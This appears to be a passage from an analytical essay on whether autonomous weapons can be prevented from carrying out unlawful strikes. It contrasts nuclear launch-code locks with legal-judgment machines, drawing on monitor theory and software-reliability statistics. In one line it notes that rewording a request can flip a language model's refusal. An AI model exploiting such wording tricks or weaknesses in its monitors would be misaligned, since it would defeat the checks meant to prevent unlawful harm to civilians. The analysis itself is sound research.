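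During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed approval from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. In July 2003, commanders said they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and received approval for all of them. The review may have been a formality, or planners may have changed or dropped the weakest proposals before they reached Rumsfeld. The approval rate cannot show which explanation is right, because it leaves out the strikes that nobody submitted.

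A machine can easily check whether an estimate of civilian deaths is above 30, but the result determines only who must judge the strike. Legality also depends on the target's importance, so a strike expected to kill 40 civilians may be lawful and one expected to kill five may be unlawful. Arkin's ethical governor used its estimates to allow or block an attack, whereas an estimate above this threshold sends the decision to a more senior person.

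Whether an order crosses the threshold also depends on what goes into the estimate. At the warehouse, including the report of several dozen families could raise the estimate above 30 and send the order to the defense secretary. If the commander left the report out, the estimate might be zero and she could approve the strike herself. A fixed threshold also gives a planner who wants to avoid review a reason to produce an estimate just below it.

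### Conditions set in advance

Certificates and approvals work only if someone is available to sign in time. Some autonomous systems, such as defenses against incoming missiles, act too quickly for that. Others, such as underwater vehicles on long surveillance missions, act so slowly that an operator cannot stay attentive. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) suggests that commanders could authorize such systems beforehand through an "advance control directive". The idea comes from medicine, where patients use advance care directives to record which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide.

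Before issuing a directive, commanders would study the system in simulations, exercises and trials. A simulation could slow down a fast system so people could examine each decision, or speed up a slow one so they could follow its behavior. For a swarm of robots, planners could run many simulations and use the range of results to write guidance. The people who authorized the system would need to be confident that it could identify legitimate targets, and they would remain accountable for its use.

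Devitt proposes a method and leaves the specific legal requirements to whoever writes each directive. One of her examples is a fleet of underwater vehicles that might stray into another country's waters or damage a protected reef. The directive could give the boundary of those waters as coordinates, which a vehicle could compare with its position. The commander would judge how much risk to the reef was acceptable. The system could also hand some decisions back to a person during the mission. The Ocius Bluebottle, an autonomous surveillance vessel, does this when it needs a remote operator to avoid a collision.

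The comparison with medicine has limits. A patient's directive concerns the patient's own body, and a doctor can consider whether the patient foresaw the present situation. Civilians near a target have not consented, and a fast weapon leaves no time for consultation. Advance control directives are therefore most suitable for actions that an unforeseen fact is unlikely to make unlawful, such as shooting down missiles over open sea. They are much less suitable for attacking a building whose occupants may change from hour to hour.

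### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

In *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026), Blycha, Myint and colleagues describe the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which would evaluate legal conditions while an AI system is operating. They developed it mainly for AI agents that act on behalf of companies and governments without a person approving each action, but their definition of an agent includes autonomous weapons, and they also consider how a military mission plan could work within the architecture.

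Existing protocols can show that an agent has technical authorization, but not who is legally responsible for the agent, under what legal authority it acted, or whether anyone validly granted that authority. Blycha and colleagues start from this problem, which also affects launch codes.

Under the architecture, a registry would link each AI system to at least one person or organization legally responsible for it. The system would also have a cryptographic link to "smart legal instruments", legal documents that software can evaluate before the system acts. A "legal context clause" in such a document could bring in the legislation, regulations and court decisions in force at that moment. The architecture also provides a way to revoke the system's authority.

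Some clauses would be deterministic, meaning the same facts always produce the same answer. Others would need "semantic evaluation", which depends on what the words mean. Under Devitt's directives and this architecture, the legal questions for an armed drone might divide as follows.

| Legal question | Advance control directive | Autonomy Under Law Architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the drone? | The people who authorized it | Software checks the registry |
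| Is the drone within its permitted area and time? | The drone checks limits in the directive | Software checks a deterministic clause |
| Has the law changed since planning? | People must revise the directive | Software applies the legal context clause |
| Is the target a military objective? | People decide beforehand whether the drone can recognize such targets reliably enough | Software can apply a definition, but people must decide whether to trust the drone's identification |
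| Would the civilian harm be excessive? | People judge this beforehand and set limits | People judge this, or software has to interpret the word "excessive" |

The legal context clause could be useful when the law changes. For example, if a court ruled a practice illegal, every machine using the clause could receive the new rule without anyone rewriting its orders. But the clause would not distinguish between the two warehouse orders, because the law is the same in both. And if a language model had to decide whether the expected harm was "excessive", it could make the same mistakes as the models in *WARBENCH*.

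People would still have to draft the instruments, grant the authority and answer for the results. Blycha and colleagues list drafting and defense use among the architecture's limits and treat its empirical validation as an open question. The registry would probably be most useful after an unlawful attack, when investigators would need to know who had authorized the machine and on what terms.

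## Why "never" could be promised for unauthorized use but not for unlawful use

The designers of nuclear weapons could promise that a locked weapon would stay locked without the right code. None of the machines or certificates proposed for dealing with unlawful orders comes with as strong a promise. Authorization checks and legality judgments differ in the evidence they need, how precisely the right answer can be specified, and how someone could prove that they work.

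The nuclear promise was more limited than "never" suggests. Donnell gives numerical limits for premature detonation but none for deliberate unauthorized use. He also concedes that some aspects of a design "can never live up to the perfection implied by 'assured safety'". The closest thing to a number for unauthorized use is the chance that an intruder guesses the code, which designers can make as small as they like by adding digits.

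### A mark that only authorized orders carry

Without a code, an order from a rebel officer can look just like one from the president. Designers made the two distinguishable by creating a secret code and restricting it to people in the chain of command. They later guarded against accidents in much the same way, using the unique signal, which only a deliberate act was likely to produce.

A code can block unauthorized launches because people confer authority. Whoever authorizes a launch can send the code with the order and keep it from everyone else. Nobody confers lawfulness on a strike in this way. Whether an attack on an ammunition warehouse is lawful depends on what the commander knows about families who could be harmed and how much the ammunition matters. An unlawful order can use the same words, key and equipment as a lawful one.

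Someone could judge orders and mark the lawful ones, for example with a legality certificate, but the mark would be only as reliable as the judgment behind it.

### A thousand identical orders

Suppose an automated launcher receives 1,000 orders like the warehouse order, all with the same message, valid code and sensor record. In 10 cases the commander has the report of families inside, so the strike is unlawful. In the other 990 she has no such report, and the strike is lawful. Nothing the launcher receives distinguishes the two groups, so it can't refuse all 10 unlawful orders without also refusing the 990 lawful ones.

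A fixed rule that uses only the message and the sensor record must treat all 1,000 orders alike. The launcher either obeys them all, including the 10 unlawful ones, or refuses them all, including the 990 lawful ones. If it instead refuses each order at random with probability q, it will on average carry out 10(1 − q) unlawful orders and refuse 990q lawful ones.

| Chance of refusing each order | Wrongful compliances | False refusals |
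|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 9 | 99 |
| 50% | 5 | 495 |
| 90% | 1 | 891 |
| 100% | 0 | 990 |

No value of q removes both errors, because wrongful compliance disappears only when q is 1 and false refusal only when q is 0. For each unlawful strike it avoids, the launcher falsely refuses 99 lawful orders on average. Refusing every hundredth order would do no better if the unlawful orders arrived at random.

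The proof does not depend on how intelligent the launcher is. The same table would apply to an excellent military lawyer who had only the message and the sensor record. More evidence would help, but both kinds of error could remain. Suppose a thermal camera raised an alarm in 9 of the 10 unlawful cases and mistook warm machinery for people in 5 percent of the lawful ones. A launcher that refused after every alarm would still commit one wrongful compliance and make about 50 false refusals. A launcher that refused at random would have to make 891 false refusals to get down to one wrongful compliance.

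A coded lock has an easier task. If 10 of the 1,000 orders came from intruders who did not know a six-digit code, and each intruder had ten attempts, the chance that even one got through would be about one in 10,000. The 990 authorized crews would all succeed unless they mistyped the code or received the wrong one. The lock can separate the two groups because its designers made sure they would enter different things.

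Anyone able to supply a machine with false facts could also make an unlawful order look lawful, whatever evidence the machine normally uses.

### What a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists have studied a general version of this problem, asking which rules a program can enforce by watching another system and stopping it in time. The answer starts from the distinction between safety and liveness properties, which Alpern and Schneider made precise in *Defining Liveness* (1985). A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens. If it does happen, an observer can identify the moment, and nothing afterwards can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens. No finite record can show that a liveness property has failed, because the good thing may still happen later. Alpern and Schneider prove that any property of a system's individual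 runs is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

The "never" half of the always/never rule is a safety property, since an unauthorized detonation happens at a definite moment and nobody can reverse it. The "always" half is a liveness property if it means that the weapon will eventually work after a proper order.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider shows that monitors that watch each step a system takes and halt it before it breaks a rule can enforce only safety properties. Access control is a safety property, and a coded lock can enforce it. Such monitors cannot enforce guaranteed service, which is not a safety property, because halting a system cannot make it deliver anything. Setting a deadline turns the guarantee into a safety property, since an observer can identify the moment when time ran out, but a monitor still cannot enforce it because halting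 the system does not stop time from passing.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) deals with deadlines by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. For example, a monitor can block logins for three units of time after a failure, but it cannot ensure that a system answers every request within three units. Similarly, a lock can enforce "never", but the most it can do for "always" is open when it receives the right code.

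A ban on unlawful strikes is harder to enforce than a ban on unauthorized use, although both have the form of a safety property. A monitor must allow or block a strike based only on the steps it has observed and the step the system is about to take. In the warehouse case, these are the same whether the strike is lawful or unlawful, so no monitor limited to them can forbid one and allow the other.

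Basin and colleagues require a monitor to be sound, so that it prevents every violation, and transparent, so that it never halts a complying system. For a weapon, soundness would rule out wrongful compliance and transparency would rule out false refusal. They also require a procedure that always ends in a yes or a no. Adding the commander's intelligence to the record might give a monitor enough information to tell the two orders apart, but the monitor would still need such a procedure for deciding when the expected harm is "excessive".

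### Codes, speed limits and excessive harm

Engineers can fully specify a valid code before anyone uses it. The lock compares one set of digits with another, and two people who know the code will agree on whether a crew entered it correctly. The proportionality rule does not define in advance, with the same precision, which attacks comply with it.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general words have plain cases and doubtful ones. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it may be unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of legal language "open texture". He thought lawmakers could not avoid it, because they cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not settled what they want in situations they never imagined.

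Open texture still leaves some cases clear. In the warehouse case, killing several dozen families to destroy a small stock of ammunition is plainly excessive. But if the stock supplied an entire front and the building held six civilian workers, lawyers could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the deaths would be excessive.

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the Harvard economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, lawmakers decide what is allowed before people act. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a court decides much of this afterwards. Rules take more work to write but less to apply, so they suit situations that come up often, while standards suit situations that are rare and varied.

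A launch code is an extreme example of a rule. Every attempt to enter it raises the same question, so one decision made in advance covers them all. Strikes vary much more. If proportionality depended on ten facts, each with five grades, there would be 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. Someone would have to decide beforehand which of them were lawful, although most would never occur. Arkin's table of five necessity scores avoided this work by leaving out most of the facts, so it gave exact answers to a simpler question than whether a strike is lawful.

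A language model can apply the word "excessive" to facts that nobody listed in advance. But the model's answers then determine what "excessive" means in each case, and its designers have no complete list of correct answers to check them against.

Even an exact rule can be hard to apply. Schneider gives the example of a program that must not send messages after it has read a file. To enforce this, someone has to find every way the program can send a message, including obscure ones. Similarly, someone applying a rule against attacking hospitals has to decide, for instance, whether a strike on the power line that supplies a hospital's ventilators counts as an attack on the hospital.

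### Three million trials

Even if the machine had better evidence and a clearer standard, its designers would still have to show that it applied the standard reliably. The obvious way to try is to test it.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), use a simple model of failure. If a program fails on each input with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see how much a clean record shows, set this chance to 5 percent:

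(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher, a clean record would occur less than 5 percent of the time. Statisticians therefore say that the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence.

| Independent trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
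|---|---|
| 322, as many as Mavi and colleagues' unlawful prompts | about 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

To match the nuclear limit for accidents, a legal judge would therefore have to complete about three million trials without a failure. A single failure would raise that number to about 4.7 million. Testing would also require a separate set of lawful orders to measure false refusals.

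The trials must also represent the orders the machine will receive in use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that testers cannot use a program's record in one environment to predict its reliability in another. This limitation is serious for a weapon because a new war brings new kinds of target, and an enemy who discovers which cases the machine gets wrong can create more of them.

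Correcting each failure as it appears does not solve the problem, because the common faults tend to show up first and the rest take longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A correction can also introduce a new fault, so testers may need another long trial to be confident that the program has improved.

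Butler and Finelli at NASA concluded that testing could not establish the reliability required of aircraft computers. For a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, testing one copy until its first failure would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. But they noted that testing may be feasible for a system that receives few inputs and can process them much faster than they arrive in use. With the same reliability requirement and a tenth of a second per test, testing would take about 16 months for a system that receives one input a day and 16 days for one that receives one input a month.

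A launcher that receives a few orders a day is much closer to these slow systems than to a flight computer. If a language model took ten seconds per order, 100 copies could process three million orders in about three and a half days, so computing time is not the main obstacle.

Checking the answers is much harder. Butler and Finelli point out that testers must determine whether each output is correct. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and observed that cheaper computers had made very extensive tests feasible. Other doubts then became more important, such as whether testers could trust the "test oracle", the means of telling right answers from wrong ones. The oracle for a coded lock is a list of valid codes, but for a system that judges legality it would have to be a panel of lawyers. If one lawyer spent an hour on each of three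 million cases, the work would take 1,500 years at 2,000 hours a year.

The lawyers would also make mistakes. If they were wrong in one case out of 100, a perfect machine would appear to fail 30,000 times, while a machine that had learned to make the same mistakes would appear never to fail. Testers could avoid this problem by using only obviously illegal orders, and they might be able to prove a very low failure rate for those. But they would learn little about disputed cases, where legality is hardest to judge.

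According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### What could take the place of melting points

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that if an observer starts with no opinion about a program and it runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for at least t more hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%. A 50% chance of a billion more hours would require a billion hours of testing. A much shorter test can justify the same confidence only if the observer already had strong scientific grounds for confidence before the test.

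Nuclear engineers could promise "never" for unauthorized use because of the physical properties of their materials. It is not obvious what could justify the same promise about unlawful use for a machine that has learned to judge legality.

Engineers of physical structures often rely on safety margins. If a beam holds twice its working load, it should also hold lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually lacks this continuity because it fails on particular, unexpected combinations of events, without a measurable stress that builds until something breaks. Language models have a similar weakness, since rewording a request can turn a refusal into an answer. Designers could restore some continuity by building a model so that a higher estimate of civilian deaths never made it more likely to fire. This would be a useful safeguard, but it would depend on the quality of the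 estimate.

Mathematical proof can show that a program has a particular property for every possible input. Programmers might prove, for example, that a weapon cannot fire unless its legal judge has returned the answer "lawful", but this would not prove that the answer is right. Littlewood and Strigini note that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. For a legality judgment, the description would have to include a formal definition of excessive harm, and nobody has one.

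Several judges could vote, so that one mistake would not be enough to cause an unlawful strike. Butler and Finelli calculate that if three programs each fail independently on one input in a million, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Such figures are unreliable because separately written programs do not always fail independently. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

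Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version of a program fails, another is more likely to fail too. Judges of legality would probably have the same problem with difficult proportionality cases, especially if they had learned from the same texts. Testing may not reveal these shared failures. Butler and Finelli describe programs that would fail together about once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent, but actually do so once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably find no shared failures.

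A developer's earlier successes offer only modest support. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if the developer's method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, an observer with no prior opinion of the method should put its chance of succeeding next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is 11/12, leaving a one-in-12 chance of failure.

The practical alternative is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear power guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, and that require plants to get the rest of their protection from separate safety mechanisms. This figure is not a universal limit. In 2011 they stressed that how reliable engineers can show software to be depends on the system, and that some nuclear protection systems could in principle consist of a few lines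 of code. A large language model is far more complex, so a weapon that used one to judge legality would also need other protections, such as a restriction to areas with few civilians.

### Honest code holders

One objection is that the contrast overstates how reliable nuclear controls have been, because "never" always depended on honest and careful people. The president's codes have not always been safe. Knight-Boyle cites a report that Bill Clinton lost his for months. After the 1981 attempt to assassinate Ronald Reagan, someone at the hospital threw away his clothes with the code card still in his pants, and the FBI later recovered the codes from a trash can.

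The objection is correct, so the promise should include the condition that only entitled people have the codes. But people can check that condition and restore it if it fails. An aide can ask to see the president's card, and officials can replace a lost code. If Clinton's codes were missing for months, someone failed to make this simple check.

A similar promise about lawfulness would be that no unlawful strike will occur as long as the machine has all the relevant facts and judges them correctly. Meeting that condition is almost the entire problem, and nobody can confirm that it has been met by looking at a card.

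### Refusing every order

A launcher that never fires will never fire unlawfully, so in one sense "never" can be promised for unlawful use too. Schneider points out that a monitor that enforces a stricter policy also enforces the looser one, and that the strictest policy forbids everything. Nuclear engineers could likewise have guaranteed that their weapons would never be used without authorization by permanently disabling them. Their problem was difficult because the same weapons also had to work when the president ordered their use.

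Refusing everything can still be the right choice for some uses of a weapon. Refusing all 1,000 warehouse orders is better than obeying them all if one wrongful compliance is more than 99 times as bad as one false refusal. A government could reasonably take that view of machines that bomb inhabited buildings. That view would be harder to defend for a system that shoots down incoming missiles, because a false refusal could kill many people.

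### No-strike lists

Some legal requirements can be reduced to exact rules. A no-strike list gives the locations of protected sites such as hospitals and places of worship, and a computer can compare each target's coordinates with those locations. Engineers could promise that a launcher would never accept a target within 200 meters of a listed site. This promise is similar to the one they made about codes. They can specify the rule in advance, the launcher has the coordinates it needs, and a short program is much easier to verify than a language model. Schneider also shows that monitors working together enforce all their policies, so designers can add the list to a coded lock without weakening either.

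Such promises are worth making, and they narrow the gap between what is authorized and what is lawful, but a strike can comply with the list and still be unlawful. The list will omit a clinic that opened last night or a warehouse where families arrived this morning. It may also block a lawful attack, since a listed site can lose its protection if enemy forces fight from it. People still have to decide which sites belong on the list and keep it up to date.

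### Human judges

Humans can't guarantee that they will judge legality correctly either, as the My Lai killings and the dispute over the boat strikes show. Nobody has tested officers on three million orders, so it may seem unfair to require such a test of a machine.

Comparing a machine with people is often a more useful way to decide whether to use it than demanding that it never make a mistake. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about robotic surgery, arguing that human surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk to patients.

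The comparison also needs far fewer trials. Suppose officers misjudge 5 percent of cases and a machine misjudges 2 percent. A test with about 600 cases for each would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Lawyers could examine that many cases carefully, though they would probably still disagree about some.

If a machine won this comparison, its owners could promise only that it makes fewer mistakes than those officers on cases like those in the test. Launchers running the same model would also tend to share its mistakes, although a single correction could be applied to all of them.
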